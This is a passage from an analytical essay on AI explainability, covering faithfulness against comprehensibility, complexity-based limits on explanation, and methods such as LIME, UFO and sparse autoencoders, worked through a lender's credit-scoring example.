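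A short explanation can still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, because a person who understands a pattern can replace a long list of observations with a short description. But they point out that compressing a file into a zip does not generally help anyone understand it better.

Experimental evidence for measures of this kind is mixed. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested how well heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, helped people predict the classifier's output. They measured a heat map's complexity by how far a standard image format could compress it. In one of three tasks, simpler heat maps were clearly more helpful. In another the result was inconclusive, and in the third none of the heat maps helped.

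Porcedda does not treat complexity as the whole story, and brings in the reader through a second number, the tolerable complexity ω_b. Understandability U then depends on how the explanation's complexity compares with the reader's tolerance:

U = exp(−(ω / 3ω_b)²).

U is about 0.89 when the complexity equals the tolerance. It stays close to 1 for much simpler explanations and falls towards 0 for much more complex ones. Porcedda also proposes 1 − tanh²(ω / 3ω_b), which has a similar shape but falls more slowly.

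Suppose that the auditor has a tolerance of 12, the customer 2.5 and the hurried customer 1.5. With the total complexities above, the first formula gives:

| Explanation | Auditor | Customer | Hurried customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sign rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-of-three rule | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Full points table | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

These values resemble the chances of understanding assumed at the start of the lender example only because the tolerances were chosen to match them. Porcedda does not estimate any actual reader's tolerance, but plots the result for a range of possible tolerances in a worked example about classifying iris flowers, where the rules have an average complexity of 3. The values also depend heavily on whether complexity is summed or averaged. With averages, the full points table would have a complexity of 1.6 instead of 8, and the hurried customer's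 score for it would rise from 0.04 to 0.88.

A deeper problem is that readers in the formula differ only in how much complexity they tolerate. A less complex explanation always gets a higher score, so all readers must rank the lender's explanations in the same order. But an auditor who works with scorecards every day may find the points table easier than three overlapping rules. An engineer may prefer the navigation system's log to a symbol on a map. Bohlender and Köhl note that a deaf driver cannot use a spoken explanation, however simple it is. A single tolerance can represent a lack of time or patience fairly well, but not differences in what readers already know.

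### Explanations for a normal reader

Some properties of a thing depend on how people respond to it, yet we ascribe them without saying which people we mean. Foxglove is poisonous because eating it would harm a normal person, and it would still be poisonous if a few people were immune. Comprehensibility might work the same way. On this view, an explanation is comprehensible if a normal reader would understand it, even if no one ever reads it.

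For Bohlender and Köhl, something explains an aspect of a system to a target group if processing it would make any representative member of the group understand that aspect. Representative members have the knowledge and abilities typical of the group, so an accident symbol on a map can still count as an explanation for drivers even if one driver cannot read maps.

This definition suits anyone who has to set a standard. A regulator cannot test a refusal letter on every customer, but it can require letters that an ordinary customer would understand. The result depends heavily on who counts as ordinary. A customer with time to read has an 80% chance of understanding the two-of-three rule, but a customer in a hurry has only a 50% chance, and many people read lenders' letters in a hurry. Bohlender and Köhl concede that it is rarely possible to specify a group's characteristics precisely. They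 also require that any representative member should understand the explanation, which is very strict. In the lender example, even the one-sign rule fails with 5% of customers, so a practical standard would have to state what share of readers must understand.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) keeps the representative reader but adds a context and a goal to the definition, and requires only that an explanation contribute to understanding. With these additions, the comparison with poison seems less an alternative to relativity than a convenient way of handling it. "Poisonous" needs no qualification because human bodies are similar and nearly everyone who uses the word has the same concern, whereas readers of explanations have less in common.

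Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, looks for a position between complete objectivity and complete subjectivity. He accepts that an expert and a layperson can ask the same question and need different answers, but rejects the more radical idea that the audience also decides what counts as an adequate answer, because the quality of an explanation could then depend on the asker's mood. For example, a refused applicant may want to know the smallest change that would have led to approval. Any adequate answer has to draw on facts about where the model switches from refusing to approving, and the applicant's preferences cannot change those facts.

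Räz thinks that an explanation needs both a basis in fact and a psychological role, and that each tends to get in the way of the other. To play its psychological role, an explanation must be one that people can grasp, at least after suitable training or with guidance. In science, he argues, the community's consensus settles whether they can. A proof that only its author can follow would not yet qualify, although it might once other mathematicians had learned its author's methods. But the community can be divided or wrong, so consensus does not make the matter fully objective.

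Consensus is a sensible test for scientists, who train in similar ways and check each other's work. It is much harder to apply to borrowers, who have no shared training and no forum in which to agree that a letter is clear. Räz describes a dilemma in simplifying an expert's explanation for laypeople. If nobody says how the simplified sketch departs from the full account, it may mislead, but listing every departure would bring back the complexity that the sketch was meant to avoid. The list is short for the two-of-three rule, which is wrong about only two applicants, but a simple sketch of a large network might need a very long one. Räz suggests having an expert guide each layperson through the differences that matter for their goals, and accepts that this takes much more work than giving everyone the same sketch.

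### What does not vary with the reader

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, deny that explanation depends on the audience. Their main example is an 18-layer neural network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. An explanation of one classification could list the numbers that represent the image, every weight in the network and the rule for choosing the most probable category. The classification follows logically from this list. Almost nobody could understand the list, but Erasmus and colleagues still count it as an explanation.

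Erasmus and colleagues reason that making an explanation more complex does not break the logical connection. If a conclusion follows from a law and some facts, it still follows when we replace that law with several smaller ones that together imply it. The new explanation is harder to understand but explains just as much. Understanding, however, depends on the person. The engineer who built the network may understand an account of it that a radiologist does not. Erasmus and colleagues use the word "interpretation" only for the process of turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

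Philosophers who favour pragmatic accounts object that an explanation succeeds only if it suits its audience. Erasmus and colleagues reply that although people need an explanation to understand something, they can have one and still fail to understand. Students, for example, often receive correct explanations before they can make sense of them.

The reply is convincing, but it is consistent with comprehensibility depending on the audience. Erasmus and colleagues agree that understanding varies from person to person, and in their theory it is the only thing that does. The reply does change how to describe the drawback of a complicated model. On their view, such a model is no less explainable than a simple one, but some people cannot understand the explanation.

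Ayonrinde and Jaburi reach a similar division by different reasoning. They think that each network has only one ideal explanation, but that the best explanation to give depends on the interpreter in two ways.

Comprehensibility depends partly on the interpreter's existing concepts. Researchers often study networks with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into individual features. Anyone who uses it assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that the network represents them in a mathematically simple (linear) way, so the features it finds depend partly on those assumptions. Researchers make such assumptions partly because they expect the results to be easier for people to understand.

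The other is the interpreter's goal. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly in one direction can work with a less precise explanation than someone who wants to guarantee it is safe. How to measure precision also depends on the goal. For example, a lender who most wants to avoid wrongly telling people they would be refused should not use a measure that treats every mismatch alike.

A fixed standard of faithfulness is therefore compatible with a choice of explanation that varies from reader to reader.

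### Different questions about the same decision

*Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 proposal, starts from a developer and a regulator who study the same chart of feature scores and disagree about whether it explains anything. Faithfulness describes how the chart relates to the model, but the two readers disagree because they have different questions. Instead of a separate explanation for each kind of reader, the paper proposes "hospitable" interpretability, in which a single record of a decision answers several legitimate questions. The record labels each answer with the question it addresses, draws every answer from the same decision, and shows where the answers differ.

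The lender's model shows how answers can differ without any being false. An applicant with a missed payment, high debt and one minor sign has 6 points and is refused. A developer who asks which sign counted most should be told it was the missed payment, which added 3 points. The applicant, who asks what to do before applying again, should be told about the debt, because paying it off would lower the total to 4, while the missed payment has already happened. If they received separate documents, each might conclude that a different sign was "the reason" for the refusal, but a shared record would show them both that there were two questions.

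Keeping the answers together also makes it harder for a lender to tell a customer one thing and a regulator another. The drawback is length. The customer in a hurry has to find the right answer among several, and may still not understand it. The proposal is therefore a good corrective to the idea that audiences differ only in ability, but it does not remove differences in ability. (Choosing one explanation for a mixed audience is a separate problem, which involves weighing some readers' interests against others'.)

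A survey by Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), reported in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, supports the emphasis on purpose. It covered 35 specialists in explainable AI (32 researchers and 3 data scientists) and 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets and could plausibly use an AI system for personal investment. Participants rated the importance of twelve properties of explanations on a five-point scale, for purposes that included deciding with an AI's help and auditing a model. One property was completeness, which meant that an explanation covered everything the AI uses or applied to many of its recommendations.

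| Property | Specialists, decision support | Specialists, auditing | Users, decision support | Users, auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.14 | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.78 |
| Completeness | 3.11 | 4.37 | 3.59 | 4.19 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.97 | 3.49 | 4.19 | 3.72 |

Among the specialists, completeness came last of the twelve properties for decision support but third for auditing, while comprehensibility ranked higher for decision support than for auditing. The users' ratings shifted in the same way. Liao and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how the purpose affected their priorities, though with only 67 participants they could easily have missed one. Compactness was near the bottom for both purposes, which suggests that people distinguish short explanations from understandable ones.

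The ratings record how much people say they value comprehensibility, not how comprehensible any explanation is to them. An auditor may care less about ease of reading because the job allows more time. One specialist made a similar point about a person adjusting a system's settings, who can "stop and think for a while". The survey is good evidence that readers' purpose affects how much difficulty they will accept, but not that it changes how hard the same text is to understand.

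### Measuring whether people understand

*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) distinguishes giving an account from making sense of one, and treats the recipient's understanding as something to find out by observation. Researchers mostly assess understanding by asking people to predict the model's output, testing whether they perform better at a task, or asking them how well they understand.

Colin and colleagues used prediction in experiments with 1,150 participants. People studied images along with a classifier's outputs, and some of them also saw heat maps. The researchers then showed them new images without heat maps and asked what the classifier would say. There were three rounds, each with five images to study and seven to predict. The score for an explanation method after K training images is

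Utility-K = (accuracy of people who trained with explanations) / (accuracy of people who trained without them).

A score above 1 means that the explanations helped. In a task where the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background, the best method raised accuracy in the final round from 62.9% to 84.1% and scored 1.34 overall. When the task was to tell two families of leaves apart, the best methods scored 1.13. One of these, Saliency, had been among the weakest on the wolves and huskies. In a third task, with two species of fox that the classifier often confused, no method was significantly better than no explanation.

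Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps fail on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. A viewer who sees a highlighted ear can't tell whether its shape or its width matters. If they are right, comprehensibility depends on the subject matter as well as the reader and the format.

Researchers face a difficult choice about whether to show participants the explanations during the test. An explanation that simply encoded the classifier's answer would let participants predict that answer perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier works. For this reason, Colin and colleagues hid the heat maps and tested what people had learned from them. They let participants look back at the training examples so that memory would matter less. Baer and colleagues withheld only the AI's answers and left the explanations on screen, which tests whether people can read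 an explanation while it is in front of them. A customer who can refer back to the lender's letter needs only this ability.

Prediction scores also mix comprehension with fidelity. A customer who understands the one-sign rule perfectly will predict the model correctly in 81.25% of cases, which is the rule's fidelity. A group of customers with the full points table would average the same score if 62.5% of them understood it and the rest guessed with even odds. The score alone therefore doesn't show that the rule needs to be more accurate and the table clearer. Porcedda's definition of understandability avoids this problem because it concerns how well a reader can reproduce the behaviour the explanation describes. Researchers could apply it by checking people's answers against the rule they were given as well as against the model.

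People can even predict a model well for the wrong reason. Some participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. Readers of the lender's past records could make the same mistake, since a rule based on debt alone fits those records perfectly. Asking them to state the rule, or testing them on an applicant with debt but no missed payment, would reveal the error.

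Success at a real task is closer to what most readers want than success at prediction, which does not guarantee it. Liao and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that prediction tests do not reliably show how well people will perform when they use an AI system to make decisions. But task performance also depends on things other than comprehension. Bohlender and Köhl describe an engineer who is given a finished fix for a bug and installs it without understanding what was wrong. Baer and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which incorrect explanations led people to classify birds and buildings less accurately. They point out that the explanations may have changed how much people relied on the AI without changing how well they understood it.

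Asking people directly is easy, and explanations often do well by this measure. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) had 128 participants rate charts that explain AI models, with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations raised perceived understanding by an average of 0.35 on the rating scale and perceived trust by 0.26. These ratings are useful for showing how the charts felt to read, but readers can find something clear and still misunderstand it.

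Psychologists call one form of this mistake the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts, Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they know how bicycles and zippers work until someone asks them for a detailed explanation, and then their confidence drops sharply. Chromik and colleagues similarly found that people who had seen explanations of an AI model felt they understood its behaviour, but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases. According to *Explanation Navigator* (2026), this can happen when readers turn an explanation of a single case into a general belief about the model. For example, a customer who reads "we refused you because of your missed payment and your debt" may wrongly conclude that the lender refuses everyone with a missed payment, even though the explanation is true, easy to read and persuasive.

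Such a reader is the clearest reason not to let each audience judge for itself what is comprehensible. Räz, like Bohlender and Köhl, insists that a feeling of understanding is not enough. Comprehensibility can depend on the reader without depending on the reader's opinion. Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so self-reports were least informative about flawed explanations, where a researcher would most need a warning.

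## When faithfulness and comprehensibility conflict

An auditor can use the lender's full points table, so for that reader the most faithful explanation is also comprehensible. A customer in a hurry has only a 10% chance of understanding it. According to a general argument, everyone who faces a large model is in the hurried customer's position:

1. No exact description of the model is short enough for the reader to absorb.
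2. The reader's capacity cannot be increased.
3. Anything that a shorter explanation leaves out matters to the reader.

It follows that any explanation the reader can absorb leaves out something that matters.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) uses figures on reading and memory to show how far large models exceed human capacity. People read English nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, or roughly 4 billion bits in a year of reading day and night. A model with a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small for 2026, takes up 16 billion bits in a standard format, so reading it would take about four years. People can memorize far less than they can read, and the record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

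Nobody can absorb such a model in the form a computer stores it. The first premise is stronger because it also rules out any shorter description that is equally exact.

### Proofs that a short explanation leaves something out

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to prove that any explanation much simpler than a model disagrees with it on at least one input. If the explanation gave the model's output for every input, its program would also be a program for the model, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation. That contradicts the assumption that the explanation is much simpler. This is Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation would make the model unnecessary, restated in terms of program length.

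The result matters only for models that are hard to shorten, but most of the rules a lender could adopt are like that. There are 2³² (more than 4 billion) rules for approving or refusing the 32 possible applicants, and writing out all of a rule's decisions takes 32 bits. Fewer than 2²² descriptions have at most 21 bits, so fewer than one rule in a thousand can be shortened to that length. The lender's actual rule is an exception. Its five point values and its threshold are all below 8, so each takes 3 bits, for a total of 18.

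Rao's theorem guarantees only one wrong answer, possibly on an input that nobody will ever enter. Rao also claims that if a model's yes-or-no outputs are random, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of outputs must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. That cannot be right, because an explanation that listed three-quarters of the outputs and guessed the rest would be wrong on only about an eighth. Rao's calculation supports the claim only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the full list's length. But trained models are not random, so a short explanation of a particular model could do far better.

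Suzuki and Wang prove a more informative theorem, which connects the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to work out the probability of every output the model might give. Take an input x and a correct output y. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the model gives y, and C(y | x) the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Let ℓ be the length of a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with x. With all lengths in bits, and leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term,

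ℓ + log₂(1 / Q(y | x)) ≥ C(y | x).

The proof constructs a program that produces y:

1. The program contains the explanation, which takes ℓ bits, and uses it to compute the probability of every possible output.
2. A standard coding method gives shorter codes to likelier outputs. The code for y takes about log₂(1 / Q(y | x)) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 10 bits for a probability of 1 in 1,024.
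3. The explanation and the code for y are together enough to produce y. (The constant covers the fixed program that reads them, and the logarithmic term covers marking where the explanation ends.)
4. This program cannot be shorter than C(y | x), which is by definition the length of the shortest one.

For example, suppose that a language model has a one-half chance of reciting a whole novel when someone enters the novel's title. A program given only the title must contain the novel to produce it, which might take a million bits even after compression. Because the model gives the novel a probability of one half, a code based on the model's probabilities can specify it in 1 bit. A completely faithful explanation of the model's response to that title must therefore in effect contain the novel, which takes about a million bits. A model that typed random letters would have a very short explanation,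 but it would almost never produce the novel.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that when an AI performs a complex task well, an explanation of how it does so cannot be both comprehensible and completely faithful. They assume only that a comprehensible explanation must be short, so they don't have to define comprehensibility.

The theorem sets only a weak lower bound on the length of an explanation. A program can always contain the output y and print it, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the length of y. For a single input, the theorem therefore never requires more than about a page of explanation if the model's answer is a page long, and almost none if the answer is yes or no. "The model refuses this applicant" is, by this definition, a completely faithful explanation of what the lender's model does with one person, though it gives no reason for the refusal. An explanation of the whole model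 must be at least about as long as the longest one needed for any single input, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much longer.

No one can calculate C(y | x) for real tasks either. Suzuki and Wang think it is high because computers could not generate text well until large language models arrived. This suggests that no short program can generate text well, but it may only show that nobody has found one.

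They advise explaining only the behaviour that matters for a given use, and designing regulation on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. They also mention that replacing the original model with a surrogate would avoid the conflict. If the lender made the two-of-three rule its actual policy, the rule would explain that policy perfectly, but the decisions for two of the 32 applicants would change.

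*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) defends the more extreme conclusion in its title. The theorems above do not support it. The ability to recite a novel has little value but no short explanation, and a model that always added columns of figures correctly would be useful and easy to describe. Even this paper accepts that partial explanations are worth having, because they can narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

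### Whether people can understand networks that generalise

The first premise fails whenever a model has a short exact description, as the lender's does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that allow neural networks to generalise to cases outside their training data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true.

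The link they draw between generalising and compression gives the principle some support. An equation and the starting conditions can replace a long table of a swinging pendulum's positions. Training data contain regularities like this because the world does, and a network generalises by learning them. A network trained on random data may memorise it but has nothing general to learn. A network that does well on new cases must therefore contain some structure that is shorter to describe than the full list of its outputs.

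A description can be shorter than the list and still be too long to read. For example, a description of the regularities a language model has learned might fill a library.

A clear counterexample to the principle would be a network that generalises well, with an account of its internal steps that passes every experimental test but that people cannot learn to use even after long training. Failing to find any explanation would be weaker evidence against the principle, since someone might find one later.

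Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, but they cite others in which researchers have found genuine algorithms. Memorised answers do not refute the principle, because it covers only algorithms that generalise. But this restriction could make the principle too easy to defend. Suppose a network handled new cases well by combining thousands of unrelated rules of thumb. A defender could exclude the network by saying it had no generalising algorithm, but its users would still lack an explanation they could understand.

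### Explaining one case at a time

People who receive a letter from a lender usually want to know about one application. Rao proves that, for a given level of complexity, the best explanation of a model's behaviour near one input has a worst-case error no greater than that of the best explanation of the whole model, because an explanation that works everywhere also works near that input. Rao also makes the stronger claim that the complexity of local explanations grows very slowly as they become more accurate, but the proof fails because it counts the complexity of dividing the local region into small cells and leaves out the complexity of listing the model's output in each cell.

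In the lender example, local explanations remove much of the difficulty. The points table is equivalent to five refusal rules, all exactly true of the model, and each refused applicant needs to see only one that applies to them. For 12 of the 16 refused applicants, a rule with two conditions is enough, such as "the model refuses everyone with a missed payment and high debt". The other four need a rule with three conditions. With the tolerance assumed earlier for the hurried customer, Porcedda's formula gives understandability scores of 0.95 for the two-condition rules and 0.82 for the three-condition rules, compared with 0.04 for the whole table.

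But a true rule about one case can still leave out what the reader needs. An applicant with a missed payment, high debt and a job change might receive the rule about missed payments and debt. After paying off the debt, the applicant would still have 5 points, and the model would refuse the application again.

A local explanation can be perfectly faithful and still give the reader no useful information, like "the model refused you because you met its conditions for refusal". *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter standard than faithfulness, under which an informative explanation must be grounded in the model and also contain information that the prediction alone does not.

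Simplifying a local explanation can make it less faithful as well. Gradient-based methods show how sharply a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. Some of them in effect replace the model f with a simpler model g. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) defines the resulting explanation gap as

G = ‖∇f − ∇g‖²,

the squared difference between the two models' gradients, added up over the inputs. Using the original model's own gradient gives a gap of zero, because that method simplifies nothing. With a simplified model, the gap can be so large that two models that behave differently receive the same explanation.

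### Teaching the reader and adding detail in stages

People can learn, but the second premise treats the reader's capacity as fixed. In Suzuki and Wang's theorem, the fixed program that interprets the explanation represents the reader, and the constant includes that program's length. A reader who already knows more can therefore understand a shorter explanation. For example, someone who owns a copy of the novel only needs to be told that the model recites it.

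Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a companion paper by Ayonrinde that proposes teaching people the concepts that machines use. Learning a new concept takes effort once and then shortens every later explanation that uses it. Teaching therefore makes sense for an auditor who reviews scorecards every week, but much less for a customer who will read one letter. People can also learn only so much, so for very large models, teaching can reduce the conflict but not eliminate it.

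The lender could also give the details in stages. The first page would give the two-of-three rule and direct two groups to read on: people whose only large sign is a missed payment, and people with high debt and a job change but no missed payment. On the second page, the lender would tell the first group that the model refuses them only if they have both minor signs, and the second group that it refuses them if they have at least one. Of the 32 possible applicants, 24 could stop after the first page, and all 32 would get the correct answer.

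The two pages together are no simpler than the points table, so staging would not help an auditor who has to check the whole model. It works when each reader needs only part of the explanation and can tell which part. For a large network, the reader may be unable to tell which of the missing details affect their case.

### What current methods give up

The conflict arises in practice with sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into features from a large dictionary and rebuild it using only a few at a time. Using fewer features makes the description shorter, and reducing the reconstruction error makes it more faithful. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, add a third requirement, that each feature should stand for a single concept so that people can tell what it means.

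They start with a simplified model in which each concept is either present or absent and no two concepts overlap. If every feature stands for one concept, then

R + D = the average number of concepts present,

where R is the average number of active features and D is the average squared reconstruction error. Any reduction in R adds the same amount to D. For example, suppose that 90% of the texts a network reads are in English, 50% are about law and 10% contain a date, so that 1.5 of these concepts are present on average.

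| Features in the dictionary | Average active features | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| English; law; date | 1.5 | 0 |
| English; law | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| English | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Now suppose that all the legal texts are in English. A dictionary could have one feature for English alone and another for English and law together. The two would never be active together, so the dictionary would average 0.9 active features with an error of 0.1. This is as accurate as the second dictionary in the table and uses fewer active features, but one of its features mixes two concepts. Training an autoencoder to be sparse and accurate therefore rewards it for mixing concepts that often occur together.

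Mencattini and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small autoencoders on artificial data with 20 concepts. Pushing each feature towards a single concept led to more active features or larger errors. However, mixing concepts may not always make a feature harder to understand, since "English legal text" combines two concepts and is still a clear idea.

They then compared pairs of autoencoders trained on Gemma, Google's family of language models, using interpretability scores from a public benchmark. In each pair, one autoencoder was sparser or more accurate than the other, and worse in neither respect. Their theory predicts that this autoencoder's features should be harder to interpret. But in one set of autoencoders, its features were scored as easier to interpret in 89% of the pairs, when chance would give 50%. That score relies on a language model as judge.

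Mencattini and colleagues take this as a sign that the score is unreliable. But their theory applies only to the best possible autoencoders, and a badly trained one can be worse than another in every respect. The scores come from automatic tests and a language model, so they cannot show whether people understand sparser features better.

Longer explanations are not always more faithful either. Rao proves that allowing more complexity never makes the best possible explanation worse, but a method may not find the best one. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) compares three methods that explain a classifier using a chosen number of features for each label. With at least one method, fidelity peaked and then fell as the number of features grew, so a shorter explanation would also have been more faithful. FLEX's fidelity kept rising, but the paper scored FLEX on the same cases used to fit its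 explanation and the other two methods on new cases, which is a harder test.

### Readers who infer too much

An omission does more harm if readers fail to notice it. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people can tell what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw explanations of models that used seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index, to predict whether a person had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The researchers randomly assigned 101 of them to a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and 99 to a decision tree. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation:

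- an importance chart, with a bar for how much each measurement matters to the model overall
- a decision surface, which plots how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary
- a counterfactual, which describes a small change that would have led to a different prediction
- the model itself, as an equation or a tree.

The models were simple enough for all these explanations to be exactly faithful, so any mistakes came from how people read them. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One was about information in the explanation, and the other was about something it left out, so the right answer to the second was "cannot infer". For example, the importance chart shows which measurement matters most overall, but not whether raising a particular measurement would increase the predicted risk.

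| Explanation | Correct about what it included | Correct about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model itself | 50% | about 27% |

(The approximate figures are calculated from the published regression results.) For three of the four explanations, participants answered questions about information the explanation left out correctly less often than the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers, so they tended to draw conclusions that the explanation did not support. Those who did so were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

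Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to misinterpret. The comparison with counterfactuals supports this, since participants were significantly better at recognising what the counterfactual left out than what any other explanation left out. The comparison with the model itself doesn't support it, because the model was the hardest to understand, yet participants were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the two charts. Each explanation had its own pair of statements, so some of the differences may come from the statements, although the researchers tried to make them equally difficult.

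The study gives a stronger reason not to treat comprehensibility as one quantity. Participants who scored higher on what the explanations included were not significantly better at recognising what was missing. If comprehensibility means only grasping what an explanation includes, the decision surface scores far higher than the counterfactual, 85% to 53%. But the published test results imply that, for each type of explanation, only about one participant in five correctly answered both the question about what was included and the one about what was missing.

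The chances of understanding assumed in the lender example have the same weakness. The applicant with a missed payment, high debt and a job change may understand that the model refuses everyone with the first two signs, and still conclude that paying off the debt would be enough. The example would need a second figure for the chance that the reader avoids this mistake. The lender could raise that chance by adding "paying off your debt may not be enough" to the letter, but the customer in a hurry would then have one more sentence to read.

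## Scores that weigh mimicry against ease of understanding

A designer has to show people an explanation even when no candidate is both fully faithful and easy to understand. Many computer scientists therefore score each candidate on how closely it mimics the model and on how hard it is to follow. A program then searches for the candidate with the best combination of scores.

### LIME's objective

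Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wrote the best-known formula of this kind when they introduced LIME, which explains one case by fitting a simple surrogate to altered copies of it. For a case x, LIME's explanation is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ],

which means the surrogate g for which the sum in brackets is smallest. The terms have these meanings:

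- f is the model, and G is the family of surrogates on offer, such as decision trees or linear formulas.
- πₓ gives each altered copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from x.
- L is the surrogate's local error. LIME squares the difference between the model's output and the surrogate's for each copy, multiplies it by the copy's weight, and adds up the results.
- Ω(g) is the surrogate's complexity, for example the depth of a tree or the number of inputs a linear formula uses.

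In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for surrogates with at most K inputs and to infinity for all others. Although the formula appears to let enough extra accuracy outweigh extra complexity, this choice means that no gain in accuracy can justify more than K inputs, and using fewer does not lower the penalty. They suggested that K could be as large as the user can handle, but they kept it constant and left other values to later work.

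Even before scoring, the explanation's vocabulary limits how faithful the surrogate can be. LIME describes a text by which words are present and an image by which patches are visible, whatever features the model uses internally. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

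The lender's model shows what the cap does. Take an applicant with all five warning signs, and make altered copies by removing signs in every possible way, which gives the 32 possible applicants. Let a linear formula predict 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and suppose for simplicity that all copies count equally. The best formulas under three different caps are:

| Cap on signs (K) | Signs used | Average squared error | Decisions matched after rounding (of 32) |
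|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed payment | 0.152 | 26 |
| 3 | missed payment, high debt, job change | 0.082 | 30 |
| 5 | all | 0.074 | 32 |

After rounding, the three formulas make the same decisions as the one-sign rule, the two-of-three rule and the full points table.

A true penalty would apply to each sign instead of capping the number of signs. A penalty between about 0.004 and 0.035 per sign would select three signs. A higher one, up to about 0.098, would select one sign, and a lower one would select all five. The formula doesn't determine which penalty is right for a customer. The error measure also matters. The two minor signs together reduce the squared error by only 0.008, although they correct the decisions for two applicants.

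Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME* that LIME's surrogate can degenerate when the weights πₓ make the neighbourhood too small, even though a complicated model often looks simple in a small enough region. A likely reason is that every altered copy differs from the original by at least one whole word or patch, so a very narrow neighbourhood gives all the copies almost no weight.

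Ω counts the inputs an explanation uses because a computer can do this without human feedback. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, such brevity is a proxy, and only tests with people can establish actual interpretability. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that interpretability depends on the audience, but their Ω does not take the reader into account.

### UFO's two objectives

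In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to define faithfulness and comprehensibility exactly, with several levels of each. Their method explains image classifiers through concepts, such as "bed" or "pillow", that people have labeled in a set of images. The classifier first turns an image x into a list of internal features, f(x), and its last part, g, turns those into a score for each possible scene.

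A UFO explanation replaces g with two simpler steps. The first, h_conc, estimates from the features which concepts the image contains. The second, h_pred, works out the scene scores from a chosen set of K concepts. UFO selects the concepts and both steps by minimising

λ₁ · L_mimic + λ₂ · L_align.

L_mimic measures how far the explanation's outputs are from the model's. L_align measures how far the estimated concepts are from the labels people gave. Its purpose is to make the number called "bed" respond to beds.

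The levels of faithfulness differ in what the explanation has to mimic. The strictest level requires it to match all the model's scores on every possible image, which Ramaswamy and colleagues considered intractable. The middle level requires the same match, but only on the labelled images. The loosest level requires it to match only the model's top choice. The researchers recommend the middle level for developers debugging a model and the loosest for users who want to know why it made a prediction.

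Understandability could depend on how complicated the two steps are, how many concepts there are or how each concept is encoded. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept both steps linear, fixed the number of concepts for each task and varied only the encoding. The least understandable encoding lets a concept take any numerical value, the next uses a probability between 0 and 1, and the most understandable uses yes or no. For the yes-or-no version, UFO uses human labels instead of estimates from the network's features.

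Setting either λ to zero gives a version of an earlier method. If λ₁ = 0, the explanation only names what the network's features respond to and doesn't have to reproduce its outputs. Setting λ₂ = 0 instead gives an explanation that predicts outputs from human labels without using the features.

### The scene-classifier experiment

The experiment used a neural network that had learned to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained its predictions at three levels of detail: indoor or outdoor, 16 groups of scenes, and the 20 most common individual scenes. They took nearly 20,000 labelled images, discarded concepts that were rare or closely correlated with others, and allowed each explanation 16 concepts for the indoor-outdoor task and 32 for the others. They then measured the average distance between the explanation's scores and the model's, where a smaller distance means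 closer mimicry.

| Concept encoding | Indoor/outdoor, trained on all scores | Indoor/outdoor, trained on top choice | 16 groups, trained on all scores | 16 groups, trained on top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (most understandable) | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
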